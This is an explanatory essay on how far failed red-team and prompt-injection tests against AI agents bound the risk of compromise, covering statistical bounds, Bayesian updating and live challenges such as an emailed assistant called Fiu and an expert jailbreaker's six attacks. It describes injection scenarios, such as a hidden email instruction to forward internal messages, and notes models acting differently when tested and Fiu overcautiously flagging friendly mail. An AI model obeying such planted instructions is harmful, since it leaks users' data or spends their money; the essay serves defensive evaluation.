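# What a red team's failure to break an AI agent says about the risk of compromise

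## Agents, attacks on them, and three different probabilities

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. A chatbot only answers its user in text, but an agent can send the message, edit the file or make the payment, often with nobody watching. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines agents partly by how little human oversight they work under.

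Companies and researchers test agents by attacking them, and sometimes every attack fails. The conclusion the agent's owner should draw depends on who attacked, how they attacked, and which probability the owner wants to know. There are at least three such probabilities, and they can differ greatly.

### How an attack reaches an agent

A language model receives the owner's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single stream of text. Nothing in that format guarantees that the model will obey only the owner and the user. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent reads, hoping that the agent will carry them out.

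In the direct form, the attacker is a user who types the instructions into the ordinary interface. In the indirect form, the attacker never talks to the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its September 2026 system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Later, the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox. The agent reads the hidden instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to.

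*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) traces the fault to a confusion of authority, since the author of a web page has the right to decide what the page says but not what someone else's agent does. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) likens the result to the "confused deputy", an older computer security problem in which a program with high privileges misuses them on behalf of someone who has none. The attacker needs no password or access to the conversation, only somewhere to leave text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and database records as possible places. Attackers already use such places outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites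 with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

An agent is compromised when an outsider gets it to take an action its owner has forbidden, such as leaking a secret. An injection can affect an agent without compromising it. *PlanGuard* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It sets aside injections that only make an agent produce toxic or false text, and concentrates on those that trigger unauthorised actions such as deleting files or transferring money, where the damage may be irreversible. Some cases are borderline, as when an agent writes a forbidden email but stops before sending it. Testers need to decide beforehand how to score these cases, because the count of successes depends on it.

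### Red teams and null results

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses. A benchmark gives every system the same fixed tasks, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team can tailor its attacks to each system and search for the worst case.

Red teams differ a great deal in what they know and how long they have. One might get an afternoon, one account and no information. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition with 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools for jobs such as shopping or finance, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operated a computer through its screen. Competitors saw the whole conversation up to the point where their injection would appear, and they knew the exact action they had to provoke. A real attacker would usually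 have to find these things out first.

A null result is a red-team exercise that records no successful attack. It can come from the agent's own resistance or from friction, which is anything else that stops or slows an attempt, such as a rate limit or a typo. Some of the attempts may therefore never have tested the agent.

### Three probabilities

Suppose that a red team makes 300 attempts on an email agent and none succeeds. The owner might take this as a measure of any of the following:

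- the per-attempt rate, which is the chance that one attempt, drawn from the red team's own attacks, succeeds;
- the campaign probability, which is the chance that one determined campaign succeeds, a campaign being a connected series of attempts by one attacker, each shaped by what the earlier ones showed;
- the yearly probability, which is the chance that the deployed agent suffers a compromise within a year, and which also depends on how many attackers come and how hard they try.

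The test gives direct evidence only about the per-attempt rate. Zero successes put an upper limit on that rate, called the zero-numerator bound, but do not show that it is zero.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, for a stated set of attacks and a stated target. This rate depends on the test as well as the agent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that it estimates something definite only once the testers have specified a threat model, which covers what counts as success, what goals the attacker has, and under what conditions the attacker works. For example, in July 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted a success rate of 0.2% per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark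 of indirect injections from the testing company Gray Swan. By September Anthropic was reporting 0.4% for the same model, but the reported set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and some of the test conditions had changed.

A campaign gets more than one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

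Even if attacks succeed only 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 300 times can have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Researchers also confuse the two quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak a model (get it to break its own safety rules). One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap between the scores may come more from the number of tries than from the quality of the method.

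The formula assumes that all attempts have the same chance of success, which in practice they don't. When the chances differ, the same average success rate is compatible with almost any campaign probability. Suppose an attacker might hijack any of an agent's 100 tasks, and attacks always succeed on one of them and never on the other 99. The average success rate is again 1%. An attacker who makes 300 attempts on one task picked at random has a 1% chance of getting in, but one who can try all 100 tasks is certain to get in.

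Measurements on recent models fall between these extremes. Anthropic describes a test of coding agents in which Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The "probes" in the table check what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The third column is calculated from the second with the formula above, using 200 attempts instead of 300.

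| Model and defence | Attempts that succeeded | Chance of at least one success in 200, if all attempts were alike and independent | Scenarios that Shade broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no probes | 2.68% | 99.6% | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, probes | 2.05% | 98% | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Claude Opus 5, probes | 0.39% | 54% | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, probes | 0.09% | 16% | 5 of 40 (13%) |

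In every row, Shade broke fewer scenarios than the formula predicts because its successes clustered in the weak ones. The figures Schneier quoted for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show the same pattern. Single attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 20% of attackers with 15 attempts succeeded, whereas independent attempts would have given about 38%. Clustering helps an owner whose agent does only the strong tasks, but it makes a null result less informative. Opus 5 with probes withstood all 200 attempts in 29 of the 40 scenarios. A tester who picked one scenario at random and spent all 200 attempts on it would have reported a null result nearly three times in four, even though the same attacker could break the model in the other 11 scenarios.

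None of these percentages is the campaign probability for a real attacker. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive because Gray Swan had trained Shade on these same scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and because real attackers typically don't know the deployment they are targeting and risk detection with each further attempt. But Gray Swan didn't retrain Shade on the newer models before testing them, and an attacker who studied the new model might do better. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

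The yearly probability depends partly on things no red team can observe, such as how many campaigns the agent will face. If *m* independent campaigns arrive in a year and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. For example, if *q* were 2%, the chance would be 18% with ten campaigns a year and 87% with a hundred. An agent that would fall to half of all determined campaigns, but attracts one only about every ten years, has a risk of about 5% in any given year.

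Campaigns are not really independent of each other either, since attackers copy what works. An attacker can also target many people at once. Anthropic notes of its email example that the same message can go to a thousand inboxes. One working attack can therefore raise the risk for every owner of a similar agent, including owners whose red teams found nothing.

### Why a failure weighs less than a success

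If a red team makes an agent leak a secret even once, the agent has a weakness, even if every other attempt failed. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red teaming as an "existence proof". A failed attack only makes it less likely that a weakness exists, and how much less depends on how likely the red team was to find one if it was there.

Suppose the owner thinks it an even bet that the agent has a serious weakness, and hires a red team that would find such a weakness 60% of the time. The team finds nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes the owner from 50% to

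(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%.

If the team had been in a hurry, with only a 10% chance of finding the weakness, the same null result would have lowered the owner's estimate that the weakness exists from 50% to 47%, which would hardly justify the team's fee. Both teams would report that no attack succeeded.

Even odds that the agent has a weakness may be too low. Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though at least one reader of the post disputed that. Anyone who agrees with Schneier should start out nearly certain that some weakness exists. For them, a red team's failure to break the agent is evidence only about how hard the weakness is to find.

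Bengio and colleagues write that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They explain that bugs often escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources. They add that the outcome also depends on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use, and that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results. A well-equipped team's failure still gives the owner some information, as the 29% shows.

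The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took roughly this position after some 6,000 attempts on an agent had failed. Willison thought that training models against injection appeared to make attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. These judgements are consistent, because thousands of failures can establish a very low per-attempt rate for familiar attacks while leaving the campaign probability for a better attacker largely unknown.

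Deciding how far a particular null result should move an estimate takes both statistical theory and evidence from live public challenges, fixed test sets and audits of failed attempts. Studies of adaptive and slow attacks, and data on how much effort attackers put in, are relevant to the campaign and yearly probabilities.

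## What zero successes in n attempts can prove

If 300 attempts to compromise an email agent have all failed, the true success rate is almost certainly below 5%, since at that rate about 15 would have succeeded. The rate could still be one in a thousand. Statisticians in medicine and software engineering worked out how to calculate which rates such a result rules out long before anyone attacked an AI agent, but they still disagree about how to use the answer.

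### Deriving the bound

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *n* attempts are independent and all have the same *p*, the chance that every one of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The zero-numerator bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 attempts the bound is 0.99%. When *p* is small, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* for small *p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

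Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) introduced this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. Eypasch examined published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through an injured blood vessel. The highest risk compatible with those results ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on how many patients the surgeons had treated.

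| Failed attempts, with no success | Exact bound | Rule of three | Exact bound as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | about 1 in 7 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | about 1 in 34 |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | about 1 in 174 |
| 6,000 | 0.0499% | 0.05% | about 1 in 2,000 |

The third row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the fourth is roughly the number of failed attempts that Willison discussed. Some testers publish a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves 2.5% at each end and puts the upper limit at about 3.7/*n*. Others estimate uncertainty by having a computer redraw samples from the results. That doesn't work here, because samples drawn from 300 failures contain only failures, so the interval has zero width. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that such an interval is not evidence of certainty.

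### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% means that if someone calculates such a bound after every test, using the matching formula when some attempts succeed, the bound will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular agent's true rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound. Suppose a team makes 100 attempts on an agent already known to fall to 5% of them, and all 100 attempts fail, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening. The formula still gives a bound of 2.95%, even though the true rate is known to be 5%.

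The bound is also not an estimate of *p*. A hundred failed attempts give a bound of 2.95% whether the true rate is 2%, one in a million or zero. Eypasch adds that a small series has a high bound because it contains little information, not because the procedure is more dangerous. Likewise, an agent that has survived 20 attempts may be as hard to break as one that has survived 6,000.

People who have to compare two options often want a best guess as well as an upper limit. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as that guess. In one of their examples, about 1% of a certain group of patients die preventable deaths nationally, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees none among 50 such patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 6%, while their formula gives 0.8%, which they think suggests that the new procedures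 have reduced the risk.

This seems too hasty, because at the old risk of 1%, all 50 patients would have escaped about 61% of the time anyway. Suppose an owner used the formula to compare a new agent with an old one, and 1% of attempts broke the old agent. The owner would announce an improvement after 41 failed attempts on the new agent, but the old agent would also have survived 41 attempts about two times in three. Still, Quigley and colleagues are right that upper bounds make poor inputs to further calculations, because combining several of them gives a result far more pessimistic than any single 95% figure suggests.

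### Adding what the owner already believed

The Bayesian approach starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of *p* was before the test. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having seen *a* + *b* attempts, of which *a* succeeded. After *n* attempts with no successes, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* failed attempts and no successes, it becomes Beta(1, *n* + 1), with mean 1/(*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 100%. Statisticians like it because it gives consistent answers however one expresses the probability. After 100 failed attempts, the methods compare as follows.

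| Method | Mean of *p* | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, no prior | none | 2.95% |
| Uniform prior | 0.98% | 2.92% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.50% | about 1.9% |

The gap between the two priors' estimates widens over a run of attempts. With a uniform prior, the chance that *m* more attempts of the same kind all fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the email agent, after 300 failed attempts, the chance that 300 more all fail is 301/601, so the chance of at least one success is about 50%. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 29%. Using the upper bound of 0.99% in the formula for repeated attempts would give 95%, and using the observed rate of zero would give 0%.

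Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that neither standard prior is neutral. Both put half their weight on rates above 50%, and hardly anyone believes such high rates are that likely. Their main example is a contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent had caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback built a prior from the old agent's record, with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

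They also show that a cautious estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the "conservative" upper bound on the false-positive rate in Bayes' rule gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. They got 5.3% by starting from a prior that drew on expert advice, updating it with the 13,000 negatives and using the mean of the resulting distribution. The owner of an agent could make the same mistake with an alarm that has never gone off falsely, because assuming a high rate of false alarms makes a real alarm easier to dismiss.

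One objection to an informative prior is that it lets the analyst choose the answer. Winkler and colleagues reply that the analyst is choosing anyway, and that it is better to do so openly. That seems right, but their own example shows how optimistic a prior can be without anyone noticing. They fitted the prior for the new contrast agent, Beta(0.042, 27.96), to two reasonable-sounding judgements, the mean and the 95% limit. It also implies a probability of about two-thirds that the risk is below one in a million, which nobody had asserted. Anyone who fits a prior this way should check what it implies about very small rates, because most of the probability lies there after a null result.

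Beta priors also rule out a success rate of exactly zero, so they imply that an attacker with unlimited attempts always gets in eventually. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by setting aside some probability for harmful requests that never work, however often they are repeated. When the same method is applied to a whole agent, the result depends heavily on the prior chosen for the case where the agent can be broken. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is unbreakable by this kind of attack. If the prior for a breakable agent's success rate is uniform, 300 failures raise the 50% to 99.7%. If it is Beta(1, 999), which represents a hard-to-find weakness with a mean success rate of 0.1%, the same failures raise it only to 57%. In the first case the owner has mostly learned that the agent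 isn't badly broken, which there was little reason to doubt.

### Software that never failed in testing

Software engineers faced the same problem when they had to certify programs for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) derived formulas that estimate a program's probability of failure from the results of random tests, prior assumptions and information about which inputs the program will receive in use. If engineers' view of those inputs changes, they can revise the estimate without altering or retesting the program.

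Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far testing could go towards showing that software meets the most demanding requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They calculated that, for an engineer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. This is the continuous-time version of the email agent's 50%. To have a 50% chance of a billion further hours without failure, the program would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

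Strong prior beliefs shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 faultless hours, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million. The engineer must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test. Littlewood and Strigini thought that a good development process, mathematical proofs or a record of earlier successes would help only a little to justify such confidence. If a method has worked on all of *n* past projects and the engineer knows nothing else, the chance that it works on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 86% after five successes.

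They suggested, among other things, designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. They cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. The engineers also relied on separate safety mechanisms. Willison's advice to keep agents away from irreversible actions follows much the same logic.

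The comparison with aircraft software makes AI agents look safer than they are in one respect. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults are almost harmless in ordinary use because the inputs that trigger them hardly ever occur, but an attacker who finds one can trigger it at will.

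### Kaur's likelihood ratio

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red teams. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security organisation that may benefit if developers decide their present tests are inadequate. But anyone can check the algebra by hand, and Kaur also defends benchmarks against people who call them worthless.

Instead of bounding a rate, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial succeeds if the risk is elevated, and *q*₀ the chance if it is acceptable. After *n* independent trials without a success, the likelihood ratio is

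[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

The owner multiplies the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio, so a ratio close to 1 barely changes them. For the red team that had a 60% chance of finding a serious weakness, *q*₁ is 0.6, *q*₀ is 0 and *n* is 1. The ratio is therefore 0.4, and a 50% prior probability of elevated risk again falls to 29%.

For a fixed benchmark, Kaur mostly asks whether a result can distinguish a given rate of harm from half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.07, which lowers a 50% probability of the higher rate to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. The last column of the table also compares each rate with half that rate.

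| True rate per attempt | Chance that 520 attempts all fail | Attempts needed to bring that chance below 5% | Failed attempts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A model that does harm once in a thousand attempts has a 59.4% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without doing any harm. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. It is easily confused with the chance that a model which passed is harmful, which also depends on the prior odds that the model is harmful.

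The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, an owner who starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean attempts when the rate in question is 1%, and 9,204 when it is 0.1%. Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that many trials, even a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

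#### Campaigns and positive controls

These figures apply to fixed prompts. A skilled attacker learns from each failure, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A second trial must start over with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. *Cortex* likewise treats an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial with a fixed budget.

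If the 300 failed attempts on the email agent were separate draws, the bound on the per-attempt rate is 0.99%. If they formed one campaign, the bound on the campaign probability is 95%, which rules out very little. Five failed campaigns would lower that bound to 45%, and 59 would lower it to 5%. A longer campaign should have a better chance of finding a weakness, but this increases *q*₁ and leaves *n* unchanged.

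A single failed campaign can be strong evidence that the risk is acceptable if the procedure succeeds much more often when the risk is elevated. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds in 90% of campaigns when the risk is elevated and 10% when it is acceptable. One failure would then lower a 50% probability of elevated risk to 10%, and a benchmark aimed at a 0.1% rate would need roughly 4,400 prompts to do the same. If the procedure succeeded 90% of the time in both cases, its failure would not change the probability. An owner who knows only that a red team usually breaks the agents it attacks therefore can't tell how strong the evidence from its failure is.

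Kaur made up those percentages to show how the formula behaves. Measuring *q*₁ requires a positive control, which is a target known to be vulnerable. The team attacks it the same way it attacks the agent, to check that the procedure can succeed. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable targets but almost never report how often the procedure works on them.

A small control gives only a rough estimate of *q*₁. Suppose the team attacks ten agents with planted weaknesses and breaks six. The 95% interval for *q*₁ runs from about 26% to 88%. If the team never breaks acceptable agents, its failure to break the real one could therefore lower a 50% probability that the agent is unacceptable to anywhere between 43% and 11%. Planted weaknesses may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Kaur adds that a model which behaves differently when it detects a test would make *q*₁ look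 higher than it is. The other rate, *q*₀, is even harder to measure, because someone has to supply an agent that is known to be acceptable.

#### Where the argument is weaker

Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a harmful output. For a 1% rate and 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. But a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 attempts, and a model with half that rate between two and three, so seeing just one also favours the lower rate. Kaur notes later in the paper that a single harmful output can favour either rate. When it favours the higher rate, Kaur's formulas make the clean result stronger evidence only if that rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

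The number of attempts needed also depends on which hypotheses are compared. Telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about twice as many attempts as telling a 1% rate from practically zero, and an owner may care more about the second comparison. Considering only two rates also leaves out the possibility that something was wrong with the test. If a team that breaks nine agents in ten, well defended or not, suddenly has no success against one, the owner should suspect that the attempts never reached the agent.

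Kaur's impossibility result also covers only tests that record each trial as a success or a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures the probability that each test query elicits the behaviour. By extrapolating the trend in these probabilities, testers can forecast risks among far more queries than they could run. This could make a test informative even when no trial produces the behaviour. But the forecast relies on future queries resembling past ones, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users and much less so for attackers looking for something new.

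### What the bound takes for granted

The formula 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) holds only if the attempts are independent. The owner may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of one idea than from a handful of different ideas. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe one way to allow for this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They build the assessor's doubts about independence into the calculation and derive conservative bounds for failure-free tests. The owner then has to say how strong those doubts are, which is difficult but makes the assumption explicit.

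The target must also stay the same. If the developer updates the email agent after the 200th attempt, only the last 100 directly test the version now in use, and the bound rises from 0.99% to 2.95%. Attempts that never reached the agent don't count towards *n*.

Scorers can report false successes or miss real ones. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic scorer reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that typical pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes and also flag about 30% of harmless replies. People usually notice the false alarms because somebody reads the flagged replies. Missed successes are the greater danger for a null result, since nobody has a reason to look at them. If the scorer catches 90% of successes, the bound for 300 attempts rises from 0.99% to 1.10%,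 and if it catches half, the bound rises to about 2%. If the scorer can't detect one type of leak at all, the test gives no bound on that type.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test attacks come from the same distribution as real ones. Suppose that 270 of the 300 attempts arrived by email and 30 through web pages. The bound is 1.1% for email alone and 9.5% for web pages alone. If real attackers mostly use web pages, the 9.5% bound is the relevant one, and the overall bound of 0.99% is far too low. The formulas of Miller and colleagues allow this kind of adjustment if the real mix of attacks is known.

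Red teams seldom try to reproduce that mix. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing that probes for defects with testing that samples real use, and red teams mostly probe for defects. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. A team that goes straight for the weak points may well succeed more often than the average real attacker, so its bound would be cautious for casual attacks. The bound has no such margin against an attacker with a technique the team didn't think of.

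Kaur points out that no number of failed attempts can limit the success rate of attacks drawn from a different distribution, unless something links the two distributions. To see how much the distributions might differ, Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle this, and thinks building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks.

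## Live challenges and field studies in which attackers failed

Live exercises avoid one weakness of fixed benchmarks because the attackers make up their own attacks. They are also much messier. Three exercises from 2026 involved OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a command line. Attackers failed in two of them. In the third, they failed often but also broke in repeatedly, which gives some idea of how much we can infer from a failed attack.

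### Thousands of emails to one assistant

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal secrets.env, a file of credentials. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the defence as 15 lines of instructions never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run code or send data elsewhere because an email asked it to. Fiu could send email, but its instructions required its owner's approval first.

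The challenge's website, HackMyClaw (2026), allowed any language, encoding or social engineering, as long as the attack came by email. People could try several times, but automated mass-sending would get them rate-limited or banned. The first person to send Irarrázaval the contents of the file would win a prize, which started at $100 and had reached $1,000 by 26 February.

Nobody won. The published totals differ because they come from different stages of the same challenge.

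| Date of report | Emails | Bound per email | Senders | Bound per sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 400 | 0.75% | not reported | – |
| 20 February | 4,000 | 0.075% | 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 26 June | 6,000 | 0.05% | about 2,000 | 0.15% |

The June figures come from Willison's summary of a later post by Irarrázaval, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. The reported bill for running the model also rose, from $200 in February to $500 in June. The 6,000 emails therefore almost certainly include the earlier 4,000, so adding the two figures would count those emails twice.

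#### What went wrong during the test

Google suspended Fiu's account because thousands of incoming emails and rapid automated requests set off its fraud detection. Irarrázaval needed three days to get the account back. The challenge also ran into rate limits, and Irarrázaval cut Fiu's inbox checks from hourly to once every three hours to save money.

Fiu's behaviour also changed after a few hundred attacks. It began to skip emails, saying that they looked like yet another injection attempt, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise". Some people had emailed to congratulate Fiu on reaching the top of Hacker News, the technology forum where the challenge had spread, which would have made the test harder to keep secret. Fiu replied to one of them that congratulations might be a way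 to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. Only the first 500 or so emails arrived before Fiu recorded its suspicion, and they alone would give a bound of 0.6%.

Fiu also read its mail in batches. On the first day, one commenter in the Hacker News thread *HackMyClaw* (hentrep, 2026) predicted that the defence would win because a subtle request for secrets.env is much easier to recognise among twenty clumsy ones. Irarrázaval agreed that batching affected the exercise, but said that starting a fresh assistant for each email would cost more. Later that day, another commenter noticed that the public log listed almost all incoming mail as attacks, including messages that it would probably have listed as friendly greetings a few hours earlier.

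Batches could also have helped an attacker. One commenter had won an earlier contest, against older models, by confusing the model about where one person's text ended and the next person's began. Another tried something similar on Fiu, apparently without success. On balance, the batches probably favoured the defence, though nobody measured by how much.

#### Attackers who got no answer

Attackers normally received no reply when an attack failed, so they couldn't tell whether Fiu had refused the email or never received it. One participant wondered whether Gmail's spam filter was intercepting most of the emails before Fiu saw them. Irarrázaval once had Fiu reply to the last 50 injection emails, but decided not to repeat this because of the cost.

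Irarrázaval defended the silence as realistic, since most OpenClaw assistants would need their owner's approval before replying. That seems right for a stranger's first email. But a serious attacker doesn't need feedback from the target, because they can set up the same framework and model themselves and practice on that. Participants could have done this too, though few would go to much trouble for $100.

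One commenter in hentrep's thread reported a successful prompt injection against an OpenClaw assistant running Opus 4.6, through an automated Gmail connection. The commenter thought the attack worked because OpenClaw passed untrusted emails to the model in the same channel as the user's own messages. This is only a forum comment, but the commenter named the exact software version. If the comment is accurate, the combination of model and framework that withstood thousands of emails could be exploited through email.

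The challenge also had no positive control. Irarrázaval later wrote that weaker models would have been worth testing, to see where attacks begin to work. Another commenter ran OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5, a model with freely downloadable weights, and said that it readily gave away secrets to friends who chatted with it. The emails sent to Fiu might have broken that assistant too, but nobody tested them on it.

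#### Why neither bound is an ordinary user's risk

The 0.05% bound requires independent attempts, and the 6,000 emails were not independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and emails in the same batch affected each other's chances. Counting each of the 2,000 senders as one trial deals with the first problem and gives a bound of 0.15%. But the average sender wrote three emails and learned nothing from them, which hardly amounts to an attack campaign. One person could also have written from several addresses, in which case there were fewer than 2,000 trials.

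Unlike Fiu, an ordinary user's assistant receives mostly genuine mail, so an injection doesn't arrive among twenty others that give it away. It also has to do useful work with that mail. Irarrázaval suggested that the lesson might be to treat every incoming email as a likely attack, but commenters objected that such an assistant would be useless for legitimate mail. Without ordinary emails mixed in with the attacks, nobody can tell how much of Fiu's resistance came from caution that would also make it less useful.

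The challenge also defined success narrowly, as extracting one file that Fiu's instructions singled out by name. A real attacker might instead try to have the whole inbox forwarded, or to reach the agent through a web page or document. After the first 400 failures, one commenter argued that the result was more informative about the attack surface than about the model.

### One expert and six attacks

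*My AI Survived a Pro Hacker's Attack*, from Stork.AI, retells a test by the YouTuber Matthew Berman that had the opposite design. It used a single, very skilled attacker, Pliny the Liberator, who is known for jailbreaking new models within minutes of their release. Pliny received one email address and no information about the system behind it, which had access to Berman's emails, files and passwords.

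Stork.AI gives the limit as five attempts but describes six attacks:

1. Pliny sent an emoji that concealed about three million characters, hoping to overload the model or find out which one it was. Gmail's spam filter stopped it.
2. Pliny switched to jailbreak commands, which also went to the spam folder. Berman then put Pliny's address on a list of approved senders.
3. A much larger version of the first attack got through to the system, which quarantined it.
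4. The system quarantined a jailbreak template that tried to control the format of the agent's output.
5. It did the same with a message disguised as one of the system's own internal commands.
6. Berman revealed that the agent ran on Claude Opus. Pliny rehearsed on an ordinary Claude account, then sent a word game that mixed harmless requests with questions about Berman's name and location. The system quarantined that too.

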